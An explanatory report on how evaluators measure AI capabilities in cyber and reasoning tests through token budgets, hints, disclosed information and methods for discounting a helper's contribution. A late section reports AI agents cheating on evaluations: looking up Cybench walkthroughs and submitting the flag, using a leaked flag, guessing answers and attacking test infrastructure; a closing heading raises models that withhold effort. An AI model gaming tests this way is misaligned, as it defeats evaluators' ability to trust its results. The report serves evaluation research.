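AISI points out that if a model's score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

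A plateau is stronger evidence, but it is hard to establish. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if its final slope is below 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. They estimate the slope from the last doubling of the budget:

final slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

On FrontierMath, each curve is based on 60 attempts, five at each of 12 problems. One extra success during the last doubling raises the score by 1.7 points and the slope to about 5.5, which can change whether the curve counts as flat. To rely on a plateau, evaluators need many more attempts, and preferably more tasks.

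A plateau also holds only for the scaffold and tools used in the test. McFadyen and colleagues note that a curve may flatten because of a time limit or poor management of the model's memory. On a single long task, a curve can also stay at zero until the token budget is large. No model in AISI's tests completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so below that budget a chart of completed runs would not have distinguished models that could finish the attack with more tokens from models that could not.

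Evaluators who find no plateau can still make the narrower claim that the model fails at budgets up to a stated amount. This is useful if real attackers are unlikely to spend more. But AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Failure at that budget is therefore weak evidence of what a criminal group could achieve with a few thousand dollars, let alone what a state could. The claim also weakens as prices fall, because the same money buys more tokens.

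## Help that adds knowledge of the task: hints, subtasks and disclosed information

A model with good tools and a large budget may still fail because it lacks one piece of the solution. A hint supplies that piece, so it is the kind of help that most closely resembles the graduated prompts psychologists give children. Success with a hint is weaker evidence of ability than success with a larger budget, because the evaluator did part of the work. But the amount of help a model needs shows how much of the solution it can supply itself, which a score of zero does not.

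Since at least 2024, evaluators have split security tasks into steps and gradually disclosed information about them. The advice below on building a full series of hints is an inference from these security benchmarks, AI tutors and tests of children.

### Building a series of hints

A series of hints for a model could first restate the goal in plainer words, then name the relevant concept, split the task into steps, reveal an intermediate result, and finally show a similar problem with its solution.

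Designers of AI tutors have written similar series. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a programming tutor with eight levels of help. At the lowest level, the tutor only acknowledges the student's message and encourages them. At successively higher levels, it restates the problem, points to the relevant concept, asks a leading question about the next step, describes the approach in words, works through a different problem, and gives an outline of the code with the key lines blank. At the top level, it shows the full solution. *UCO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses five levels for mathematics, from open questions with no real hint to a complete solution of a similar problem.

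Keeping a hint at its intended level is hard. Pisan's tutor sometimes showed no code, as instructed, but still identified in words exactly which comparison sign was wrong. Pisan changed the rule so that a reply at a low hint level could point to an area of the program but not name the bug. A second, stronger model checked the replies and gave a reason for each rejection. After several such corrections, the share of replies that stayed within the permitted level rose from about 77% to 100%, though each test covered only about two dozen replies. Evaluators who use an AI model to write hints should expect the same problem. Someone who has not seen the test results should check each hint against a written definition of its level.

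The simplest way to keep hint levels in order is to have each level include all the milder hints. A higher level then contains at least as much information as a lower one, although a model may still do worse with it.

### A programming task at five levels

Suppose the task is to write a program that reads a railway station's daily timetable and finds the fewest platforms the station needs so that no train has to wait. Some trains arrive before midnight and leave after it. The evaluator checks the program on timetables the model hasn't seen. The table shows invented success rates for two imaginary models, each run 100 times at each level.

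| Level of help | What the hint adds | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. None | | 4% | 4% |
| 1. Restated goal | The program must print one number and must handle trains that stay overnight | 5% | 4% |
| 2. Concept | This is a problem about overlapping intervals of time | 21% | 6% |
| 3. Steps | Split overnight stays at midnight, sort all arrivals and departures by time, and keep a running count of trains | 57% | 15% |
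| 4. Intermediate result | The correctly sorted list and running count for a sample timetable | 74% | 38% |
| 5. Solved similar case | A complete program that finds the fewest spaces a car park needs | 69% | 81% |

Without help, the models are equally bad at the task. Model A needs level 3 help to succeed in at least half its runs, and Model B needs level 5. Model A can apparently write most of the program once it has a plan. Model B makes little use of the plan but can adapt a finished program.

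Even restating the goal can reveal part of the solution. For example, "Find the largest number of trains in the station at any one time" contains the solution's main insight, though it sounds like the same goal in other words.

The threshold for Model A is uncertain. With 100 runs, a success rate of 57% has a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%, so level 3 may not quite be enough. With 400 runs, the same rate would have an interval of about 52% to 62%. Model A's fall from 74% to 69% at level 5 could easily be chance, or the model may have copied the car park program too closely.

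The 50% threshold is only a convention. In Embretson's model, it is the point where a person's starting ability and response to help together equal the difficulty of the item. A lower threshold, such as the 21% that Model A reaches when given only the concept, may suit dangerous tasks better because an attacker can keep trying. Evaluators should choose the threshold before the test and report the success rate at every level of help, since the levels are not evenly spaced.

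The same level of hint may also help more on some tasks than on others. Naming the concept could give away most of the solution to one problem and be useless for another. A test of a model's general ability would therefore need many tasks, and the evaluator could report the share that the model solves at each hint level.

### Fresh copies for every hint

A child can't forget a hint, so the tester can give the series of hints only once. By the fourth hint, the child has also looked at the problem four more times and may be tired or discouraged.

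An evaluator can restart a model from the same state, so she can give each level of hint to a copy that has seen no other hints and made no earlier attempts. With many runs at each level, she can measure a success rate instead of counting hints. She can also give a single hint without the milder ones to see how much that information helps by itself. If a long task goes wrong partway through, she can save the run at that point and give different hints to copies of it.

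Running the hint levels in random order is worthwhile even though fresh copies of the model carry nothing over between levels. A company may update its model during the test, or a server may slow down. If all the runs with the strongest hint came last, the evaluator could mistake the effect of such a change for an effect of the hint.

Wei and colleagues already use restarts to train an AI tutor. At one point in a lesson, a model writes a hint at each of the five levels. The researchers then calculate how probable each hint makes a correct reply from a "student" model whose weights never change. This could help with tasks a model always fails, because a hint can make the right answer more probable even if the model still never gives it. However, the evaluator needs access to the model's probabilities and a known correct answer. The method suits short answers better than long attacks, which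 can succeed in many ways.

Restarting also changes what the test measures. Swanson and Howard found that children kept a little under half of their improvement after the hints stopped. A restarted model keeps none of its improvement, so its response to help isn't evidence of lasting learning. To test whether a model has understood a hint, an evaluator could leave the hint in the prompt and add a new task that uses the same idea, much as Campione and Brown gave children transfer items.

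A real user would probably stay in one conversation and give a hint after each failure. The model would then see its failed attempts, which might mislead it or show it what to avoid. Evaluators who want to know what such a user could achieve should give hints the same way.

### Why the hints should come before the results

An evaluator who reads a model's failed runs and then writes a hint will naturally aim it at the point where that model got stuck. Another model may get stuck elsewhere, so the hint would help it less and comparing the two would be unfair. The evaluator may also keep rewriting a hint until one version works, then record the success as if it had taken only one mild hint.

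Evaluators can avoid both problems by developing the levels on practice tasks and fixing every hint for the test tasks in advance. They can still match hints to errors, as Swanson and Howard did, if they write the matching rule beforehand. To find out how much depends on who writes the hints, an evaluator could have two people write hints for the same tasks from the same definitions and compare the results.

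Prewritten hints can miss an obstacle that nobody foresaw, as in Tom's case, so a safety case may also need runs in which an expert watches the model and tailors her help. Evaluators should report those runs separately from the scripted ones.

### Cybench and its subtasks

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known security benchmark with built-in guidance. It consists of 40 tasks from four professional "capture the flag" contests, in which teams find and exploit flaws in a deliberately vulnerable system to obtain a secret string, the flag. The time the first human team took to solve each task is a rough measure of its difficulty, and ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes.

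The researchers divided each task into subtasks. Each subtask is a question with a known answer, and the answer to the last one is always the flag. In one task, the agent has to get past a login page that requires one-time passwords. The subtasks are to identify the file that contains the account details, the file that contains the flaw in the password check, the faulty part of that file, the kind of input that would get past the check, and finally the flag.

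Zhang and colleagues report three scores. The unguided score is the share of tasks on which the agent finds the flag without seeing the subtasks. The subtask-guided score is the share on which it finds the flag after working through the earlier questions. The subtask score is the proportion of questions it answers correctly. On the login task, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered four of the five questions, including the one about the flag, so its subtask-guided score was 1 and its subtask score was 4/5.

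The table shows the 2024 results, with one attempt at each task.

| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
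| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B Chat | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

These models are now very old, and AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solves all 40 tasks on the first attempt without hints. The older models' results are still useful as an experiment on the effects of help.

The eight models found 31 flags in 320 attempts without guidance (9.7%) and 35 in 320 attempts with it (10.9%), a gain of 1.25 percentage points. If the attempts were independent, the gain would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the results are compatible with no effect or with a gain of several points. Three models each found one fewer flag with guidance.

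The gain may be small partly because what Zhang and colleagues call "question-based guidance" directs the agent's attention but mostly leaves it to find the facts. A later question can still reveal the answer to an earlier one. GPT-4o, for example, failed to identify the file with the flawed password check, and the next question named it. The agent gets this help whether or not it needs it, so Cybench cannot show how little help would have been enough.

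Many of the tasks were also far too hard for these models, and knowing which question to ask next does not help an agent that can't carry out the attack. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. With guidance, only GPT-4o did, and it solved just one, the login page, which had taken the fastest team 52 minutes.

The limits on the agents may have hidden some of the benefit of guidance. An unguided agent had 15 steps for the whole task, while a guided one had five steps for each subtask. On a task with five subtasks, the guided agent could take 25 steps, but only five after it saw the question about the flag. Both kinds of agent could see only their three latest responses and the results of those responses, so a guided agent might lose details it had found earlier. Zhang and colleagues also tested four scaffolds with three attempts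 at each task, and guidance raised those scores by 0 to 10 points.

A better test of the guidance would give both agents the same total number of steps. It could also add a condition in which the agent gets the correct answer to each question before moving on. Comparing the agents' performance with the questions alone and with the answers added would show whether they lacked a plan or the facts.

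Partial credit for subtasks is a poor measure of how much a model gains from help. The model with the highest subtask score, o1-preview, solved four tasks with or without guidance. Llama 3.1 405B had less than half that score but solved three tasks without guidance and six with it. These numbers are small, but a model can clearly answer many of the separate questions and still fail to combine the answers into an attack.

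### Disclosing information by degrees

In newer security benchmarks, evaluators give the agent facts about the task. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 real software projects. The agent must produce an input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. The four difficulty levels differ only in the information the agent receives.

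| Level | What the agent receives | Real situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program's code | Looking for an unknown flaw |
| 1 | Also a written description of the flaw | Working from a public report |
| 2 | Also a record of where the program crashed | Working from a more complete report |
| 3 | Also the repair and the repaired code | Attacking systems whose owners have not yet installed the repair |

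Level 1 is the main test. The best Level 1 result in the 2025 paper was 22.0%, for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 scored 7.7%. Evaluators therefore have to keep settings such as extended reasoning fixed if they want to attribute a difference between levels to the information disclosed.

Researchers disagree about which levels are realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, a 2026 study, uses level 1 because it matches the position of a developer with a bug report, and objects that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. But Wang and colleagues point out that attackers routinely study published patches to work out how to attack unpatched systems. Level 3 is the normal situation for those attackers. The information counts as extra help only if the person the evaluator is worried about would not have it.

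Grading by information has a considerable advantage over counting hints, because its results can correspond to particular threats. If a model succeeds once a repair is public, for example, the time between publishing a repair and installing it has become more dangerous, even if the model can't find new flaws.

The effect can be large. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 real systems with 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. In the "Detect" task, the agent has to find a flaw without any details. In the "Exploit" task, it gets details of a specific flaw and has to write a working attack. With up to three attempts, OpenAI's Codex CLI running the o3 model succeeded on 12.5% of the Detect tasks and 47.5% of the Exploit tasks, a difference of 35 percentage points, or about 1.8 in log-odds.

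Some of that difference comes from the change in goal rather than the added information. An agent looking for flaws can succeed with any known flaw in the system, while an agent told to exploit a particular flaw has to attack that one. CyberGym has a related problem at level 0, where an agent may find a real flaw that is not the intended one. Wang and colleagues' agents came across 10 previously unknown flaws while trying to reproduce old ones. If an evaluator counts only the intended flaw, some of the apparent benefit of a description will come from telling the agent which flaw to look for.

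BountyBench also tested levels of information between these extremes and found that agents did better as they received more. The agents differed most when they had a lot of information, presumably because of a floor effect when they had little. Evaluators can disclose information to make the tasks easier, then withdraw it as models improve.

There is no natural order in which to disclose facts. In BountyBench, the agent first learns the general type of weakness. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on simulated networks, follows CyberGym's design but discloses the location first. The agent starts with only a website's address, then learns which pages have flaws, and then their types. The location probably helps more on a large site and the type more on a small one. Because each run can start from a fresh copy, evaluators could give the location alone, the type alone, both or neither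 to find out which fact the model was missing.

### When worked examples help and when they hurt

Worked examples of similar problems give a model a method to follow, and Cui and Sachan have studied this kind of help in the most detail. They tested eight of Meta's Llama models on school mathematics problems and on deciding whether a text is for, against or neutral towards something. For each model, they sorted the questions into those it solved alone, those it solved only with worked examples in the prompt, and those it did not solve either way. They treat the questions solved only with examples as the model's zone of proximal development.

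The result depends on which examples the model is given. For each question, Cui and Sachan searched for the examples that made the correct answer most probable. This requires knowing the answer, so an ordinary user could not do it. When they instead chose examples by their similarity to the question, accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on average. They describe the zone they measured as a lower bound, because better examples than the ones they found may exist. On the three-way task, however, examples chosen using the correct answer might simply steer the model towards the right label.

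Worked examples chosen by similarity also caused models to fail some questions they had answered correctly without help. These losses reached 14% of the mathematics problems and 18% of the texts. For the base version of Llama 3 70B, the losses outweighed the gains.

The questions that models could solve only with examples differed considerably between models. On the mathematics problems, the average overlap between two models was 0.84 for questions they solved unaided and 0.58 for questions they solved only with examples, where 1 means the smaller set lies entirely within the larger. Larger sets overlap more by chance, so some of the difference may come from the sizes of the sets. Even so, evaluators should not assume that a hint that helps one model will help another on the same question.

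Cui and Sachan also fitted a model of response to help that resembles Embretson's:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ·α − d + g(θᶜ·αᶜ)

Here θ is a list of the AI model's skills, α describes how much the question depends on each skill, and d is the question's difficulty. The last term applies only when the AI model is given examples, in which case g is 1 instead of 0. It combines the AI model's skill at learning from examples, θᶜ, with how much that skill helps on the question, αᶜ. Unlike Embretson's δ, the effect of help here also depends on the question, which fits her finding that help reduced the difficulty of some items more than others.

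The fitted model could predict performance on new questions without information about which examples the AI model would be given. With examples, the fitted model's AUC was 0.82 for mathematics but only 0.66 for the three-way task. In mathematics, examples tended to help more on questions that were already easier for a model, while on the three-way task they helped more on the harder ones.

An evaluator therefore can't assume that the strongest level of help will produce the best score. A model that fails with one solved case in its prompt might have succeeded with a different one, or with only the name of the concept. Before recording that a task is beyond the model even with help, the evaluator should test every level of help and try several solved cases at the highest level.

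## Separating the model's contribution from the helper's

Any model that can copy text will solve a task if the evaluator puts the full solution in its prompt. An evaluator who keeps adding help will therefore eventually see the model succeed, and the later that happens, the more of the work she has probably done herself. If she credits the model with all of it, she overestimates the model's ability, just as she would underestimate it by concluding from a poor test that the ability is missing. Overestimating could lead a developer to hold back a harmless model, or it could hide a large difference between two models that both eventually succeed.

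One remedy is to estimate how often the model would have succeeded without the help. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for doing this, and Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested both in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. The methods are for tasks that a model solves so rarely that measuring its success rate by repeated runs is impractical. A model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 needs 1,000 runs on average to produce its first success, and a single run of a long task can take hours.

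### Multiplying the success rates of stages

In the milestone method, evaluators divide a task into stages that the model has to complete in order, and test each stage separately. For each stage after the first, they give the model the earlier stages already completed, using either a human-written solution or the saved state of a run that got that far. They then multiply the success rates for the stages to estimate the success rate for the whole task.

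Suppose a model has to find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it, and then use the access to copy a protected file. It finds the flaw in 50% of runs. Starting with the flaw, it writes a working exploit in 20% of runs, and starting with the exploit, it copies the file in 10%. The estimate is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

or 1 in 100. The model had a head start in the second and third stages, and multiplying by the earlier success rates cancels it.

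The estimate is also more precise than one from complete runs. If the true rate is 1%, 100 complete runs have a 37% chance of producing no successes, and the standard error is 1 percentage point, as large as the rate itself. With 100 runs of each stage, which cost about the same in total, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, recommends milestones for a different reason. It favours tests that register gradual improvement over tests a model can only pass or fail.

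But the product only counts successes that go through the chosen stages. If the model could also get the file by guessing a weak password, and did so in another 3% of runs, its true success rate would be about 4% while the estimate stayed at 1%. On one test problem, the designers expected the model to work in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour, which was a valid way to reach the answer but missed the milestone.

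The estimate also depends on the solution from which the later stages start. On a task that involved modifying a small program, only 7 of 100 runs passed the first stage, and their solutions were poor. Restarting from those solutions gave an estimated overall success rate of 0.1%, while restarting the second stage from a human-written solution gave 4.3%. When the model worked through the stages in order, 1% of runs passed them all. A human-written solution can therefore make the estimate too high, because it gives the model tidier work to build on than it would have produced itself.

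### Putting a price on an expert's choices

For stages that a model never completes, Phuong and colleagues proposed a method they call expert best-of-N. At each step, the model proposes several actions, and software sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. An expert chooses the first one she thinks will make progress, and the model continues from there. She writes nothing herself, so her only help is the selection.

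Choosing the i-th proposal counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing the first proposal counts as 1 bit, the second as about 2.6 and the third as about 3.6. Each bit halves the estimated chance that the model would have succeeded alone.

If the expert chooses the first proposal, then the third, then the second, the total is

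log₂(1 × 2) + log₂(3 × 4) + log₂(2 × 3) ≈ 1 + 3.6 + 2.6 ≈ 7.2 bits

and the estimated success rate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or 1 in 144.

Suppose that a task has ten steps and that the model's first proposal is always good. The expert has contributed nothing, and the model would almost certainly succeed alone. But the ten first choices still add up to 10 bits, so the estimated chance of the model succeeding alone is only 1 in 1,024.

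A different formula for turning bits into probabilities would not solve this. Højmark and colleagues point out that an evaluator can add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", and each will add a bit without making the task any harder. After seven such steps, the help comes to about as many bits as the choices of 1, 3 and 2 above, although the model may be nearly certain to complete the easy task and very unlikely to complete the other. The formula would have to turn the same number of bits into two different success rates. They think that a different scale for counting help might reduce the problem slightly but would not remove it.

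### How the estimates compared with measured success rates

Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on ten tasks that involved computer commands, short programs, logic and mathematics. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o for six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 for four. They ran each task 100 times to measure the actual success rates. For the milestone method, they also ran each stage 100 times, and for expert selection, they made three runs per task with 16 proposals at each step. The table shows six of the ten tasks.

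| Task | Correct final answer | Milestone estimate | Expert-selection estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Analyse a table of food sales | 95% | 77% | 5.5% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Work out who gave no Secret Santa gift | 48% | 32% | 1.7% |
| Modify a small program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

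When the researchers counted a run as successful only if the model submitted the right value at every stage in order, the measured success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% confidence interval on only one of the ten tasks. When they counted every run with the right final answer, which is usually what matters, the measured rate was above the interval on seven tasks. Averaged over all ten, the models succeeded in 58% of runs, while the milestone method estimated 44%.

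Two of the seven misses were by less than 2 percentage points. Chance could explain those, since the measured rates have standard errors of up to 5 points, but not gaps as large as those for the freon and folder tasks. The researchers had picked tasks with a natural order, which should favour milestones. They expect the method to do worse on open-ended work such as fixing a large program, where several faults could reasonably be fixed first. But nine of the ten tasks had success rates of at least 25%, so the experiment provides little evidence about the rare successes for which Phuong and colleagues designed these methods.

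The estimates from expert selection averaged 3%, were too low on every task, and had little relation to the measured rates. The estimate for the doubling task was 0.4%, or 1 in 256. The task has eight stages, and eight first choices would give that estimate. The researchers left failed expert-guided runs out of the averages, which should have made the estimates too high, if anything.

Either of these errors in discounting help would tend to make a dangerous model look safer than it is, which is a problem for safety cases.

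### Importance sampling and weighted runs

Statisticians have a standard way to correct for selection, called importance sampling. They deliberately sample in a way that makes a rare event common, then multiply each result by

w = p / q

where p is the probability of that result under normal conditions and q its probability under the altered ones. Here, p is the chance that the model would take an action alone, and q the chance that it takes the action with the expert choosing.

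If 75% of a model's proposals at some step are useful, and the expert picks one of the useful ones at random, each useful action becomes 1/0.75 times as likely, so the correct factor is 0.75. The discount should therefore depend on the share of proposals that are useful. Expert selection instead uses the position of the first useful proposal and never applies a factor above 1/2. If 98% of proposals are useful at each of ten steps, the corrected estimate is 82% instead of 1 in 1,024.

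The researchers tried something close to this by having the expert count the useful proposals among ten at each step and continue from the best. For the Secret Santa task, the estimate rose from 2% to 36%, not far below the measured 48%. For the freon task, it was still only 24%, against a measured 91%. An expert can easily dismiss a proposal the model would have recovered from, which biases the estimate downward. Continuing from the best proposal biases it upward, because an ordinary useful action may leave the model in a worse position.

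Højmark and colleagues also suggested weighted ensemble sampling, a technique from physical simulation. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted it to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Suppose an evaluator starts 100 runs, each with a weight of 1%, and pauses them at a checkpoint. Five look promising, with a combined weight of 5%. She replaces them with 50 copies that share the 5%, so each copy has a weight of 0.1%, and cuts the other 95 runs down to 50 that share the remaining 95%. Then all 100 continue. If ten of the promising copies succeed and none of the other runs do, the estimated success rate is 10 × 0.1%, or 1%.

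The evaluator doesn't have to judge correctly which runs are promising. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the runs are grouped, though a poor grouping makes it less precise. Runs that take an unexpected route also stay in the sample, so the technique avoids the main weakness of milestones. However, Liu and colleagues used it to estimate how often a model produces unsafe text, such as a toxic story. To use it for an agent, an evaluator would have to copy the agent's files and running programs at every checkpoint. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

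These techniques discount the helper's choice among actions the model proposed. A hint is harder to discount because it may contain an idea the model would never have had. An evaluator could roughly estimate the model's unaided success rate by checking how often it has the idea on its own. If it names the right concept in 3% of unaided runs, and succeeds in 60% of runs when a hint names the concept, it should succeed by that route in about 1.8% of unaided runs. If it never names the concept in 100 unaided runs, that success rate is probably below 2%, but how far below is unknown. Like the milestone estimate, this leaves out every other route to the solution.

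### Clever Hans

An evaluator can discount her help only if she knows what help she gave. In Berlin in 1904, Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse called Hans who appeared to read, count and do arithmetic, answering by tapping a hoof. Von Osten was not cheating, and Hans also answered questions from other people when his owner took no part. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that explained how Hans did it.

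Pfungst alternated between questions whose answer the questioner knew and questions whose answer nobody present knew. When someone held up a card with a number on it, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner had seen the card, but in only 8% of 49 trials if nobody had. For sums, two men each whispered a number in the horse's ear. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right when neither man knew the other's number, and 29 of 31 when they repeated the sums after sharing their numbers. Because the two kinds of trial alternated, tiredness or a strange setting could not explain the difference.

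When the horse Hans was shown an 8 that nobody else could see, he tapped 14 times, and when he was shown a 10, he tapped 17 times. He could start tapping, but he didn't know when to stop. Pfungst found that questioners leaned forward very slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they involuntarily jerked their heads up by a tiny amount, and he stopped. Hans's remarkable ability was for noticing these small movements. With large blinders on, he was right in 89% of trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of those in which he could not.

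Bringing in a new questioner had not shown whether Hans could answer without help, because the new questioner also knew the answers. Incomplete blinding could mislead. In an earlier set of 108 trials with smaller blinders, Pfungst could not tell in 39 whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans was right in 72% of those. Anyone who counted them as "not seen" would have wrongly concluded that Hans didn't need to see anyone. In another test, Hans gave the correct weekday for 4 of 14 dates, but his keeper was present and knew those four.

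### Facilitated communication

The same mistake did far more harm when it involved people. In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports a disabled person's hand or arm at a keyboard. Some people who had never spoken appeared to write fluent sentences this way, and some of the messages contained accusations of sexual abuse.

Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) tested the 12 most proficient typists at an institution for people with autism. In one test, the typist and the facilitator each saw a picture of a familiar object, and the typist had to name their own. The pictures were sometimes the same and sometimes different. When they differed, every name that matched either picture matched the facilitator's. This design is unusually good because it can show whose knowledge produced the answer as well as whether the typist failed.

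Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, found much the same with 11 Finnish pupils. More than 80% of answers were correct when the facilitator knew what the pupil had seen. When the facilitator did not know, or had seen something else, 3 of 182 answers were correct. Two of the pupils could type some answers correctly on their own but got them wrong with a facilitator who had not seen the question, so facilitation was hiding an ability they had.

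Training doesn't seem to change this. Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) tested 21 people with autism before and after 20 hours of practice, while a screen kept the facilitators from seeing or hearing the questions. Some facilitators had reported new abilities during the practice sessions, but none appeared in the tests. A review by Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues (2018), *Systematic Review of Facilitated Communication 2014–2018 Finds No New Evidence*, found no study showing that the disabled person writes the messages. One dissenting paper, *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*, reports traces of both people's style in the writing. Even if that is right, the analysis cannot show which of them supplied the content, so it cannot establish what the typist knows.

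Most facilitators seem to have been sincere. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, in *Clever Hands* (2003), asked students to answer yes-or-no questions at random. On easy questions, such as whether a triangle has three sides, 82% of their "random" answers were correct, compared with 54% on questions too obscure for them to know. In later experiments, students tried to sense the answers of a partner who was secretly working for the researchers and had not heard the questions. They again tended to give correct answers, and often believed that these came from the partner. A helper must therefore not know the answer, because telling her not to give it away is not enough.

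### Controls for hints to AI models

Evaluators who give an AI model hints can use these controls, though applying them to dangerous-capability tests is an inference from the experiments above. The table shows invented results for one task and two hints. Both hints raise the model's success rate from 4% to about 60%.

| Condition | Hint X | Hint Y |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 4% | 4% |
| Irrelevant text in place of the hint | 6% | 5% |
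| The hint | 62% | 60% |
| A weaker model with the same hint | 58% | 7% |
| A new task afterwards, with no new hint | 9% | 41% |

The irrelevant text should have the same length and tone as the real hint, so that it shows how much of the gain comes from a longer prompt or some encouragement. Mazes and dot-to-dot puzzles served a similar purpose for the comparison group in Touw and colleagues' study. Here, little of the gain from either hint comes from prompt length or encouragement.

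Giving the same hints to a weaker model shows how they differ. With hint X, the weaker model does almost as well as the tested model, so most of the solution must be in the hint. It gains little from hint Y, so the tested model must be contributing something that the weaker one lacks. Evaluators should check that the weaker model can follow the hint, perhaps by trying several models. This control shows where the ability comes from, but not how much harm someone could do with a model and a hint together. If a real attacker would already know what is in hint X, both models are dangerous with it.

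The last row shows a transfer test, in which the model still has the hint in its prompt but tries a new task that needs the same method and has a different answer. Hint Y helps on the new task but hint X doesn't, which suggests that hint X gave away an answer and hint Y explained a method. Embretson found that help can also change what a test measures, so even a success with hint Y may reflect a narrower skill than the unaided task requires.

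When the helper responds to the model's work, the test needs a further control, because the helper can give away the solution unintentionally. In Rontogiannis and colleagues' study, for example, the model that gave the hints could see the reference solution. An evaluator could repeat such a test with a second helper who sees only the tested model's work. This helper should be unable to solve the task, since otherwise she may work out the answer herself. If the gain largely disappears, it probably depended on what the first helper knew.

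A knowledgeable expert can still contribute their own knowledge when restricted to choosing among the model's proposals. Each choice among 16 proposals can convey up to 4 bits of information, so ten choices can convey 40 bits, enough to specify any 12-digit number. Even one cue can be enough, as when the horse Clever Hans got a sum right by reacting to a single well-timed movement by his questioner.

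Evaluators could also adapt the test that uses two different pictures. They could make two versions of a program with flaws in different places, give one to the model, and brief the helper on the other. If the model keeps reporting the flaw that exists only in the helper's version, the answer is coming from the helper. If it finds the flaw in its own version despite the misleading help, it did so by itself.

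### Answers found online

A model can also get help that nobody meant to give. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the logs of its old evaluations for cheating and found that agents had looked up answers to Cybench tasks. These tasks come from competitions whose contestants often publish their solutions afterwards. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded such a walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of the secret flag, and submitted what it found. CAISI found three such cases for GPT-5 and one for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. In a separate incident, agents found a flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

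Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs, a model succeeded by searching for the solution. This would barely affect a model's average score, but it could ruin an estimate of a rare ability. If a model solves a task itself in 1 of 1,000 runs and finds the answer online in another 3, three-quarters of its successes are copied. Finding answers online also raises the score that evaluators record as unaided, so a hint will seem to add less than it does.

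Models try to cheat much more often than they succeed. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI found that rates of attempted cheating in cybersecurity tests ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The methods included searching for answers online, guessing solutions and attacking the test's infrastructure. More capable models did not clearly cheat more often, and AISI attributes much of the difference between models to how their developers trained them.

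Evaluators could prevent such searches by cutting off the internet, but real attackers have internet access, and a test without it may understate what a model can do for them. Evaluators can instead block particular sites. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, reports that Scale AI did this after catching models looking up benchmark answers. CAISI considers whether the information would be available in the situation the test is meant to imitate. Someone attacking a system through a well-known flaw can download a published exploit, so an agent that finds one has done what the attacker would do. But an undiscovered flaw has no published walkthrough, so an agent that passes a test of finding new flaws by reading a walkthrough hasn't shown that it can find them.

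## Fine-tuning as help, and models that withhold effort

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it affects every later run, whereas a hint works only while it is in the prompt. Evaluators can also fine-tune a model on thousands of worked solutions, too many to fit in a prompt. This makes fine-tuning the strongest kind of help, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because a model that succeeds after training may have had the ability all along or may have gained it from the training. Vygotsky and Feuerstein had a similar disagreement about whether help reveals or creates abilities in children.

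Whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or created it matters most when outsiders can use a model but cannot train it. One of them may find a prompt that brings out an ability the model already has, but they cannot reach one that only training can produce. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough skill and money can train the model too.

### Revealing an ability or creating one

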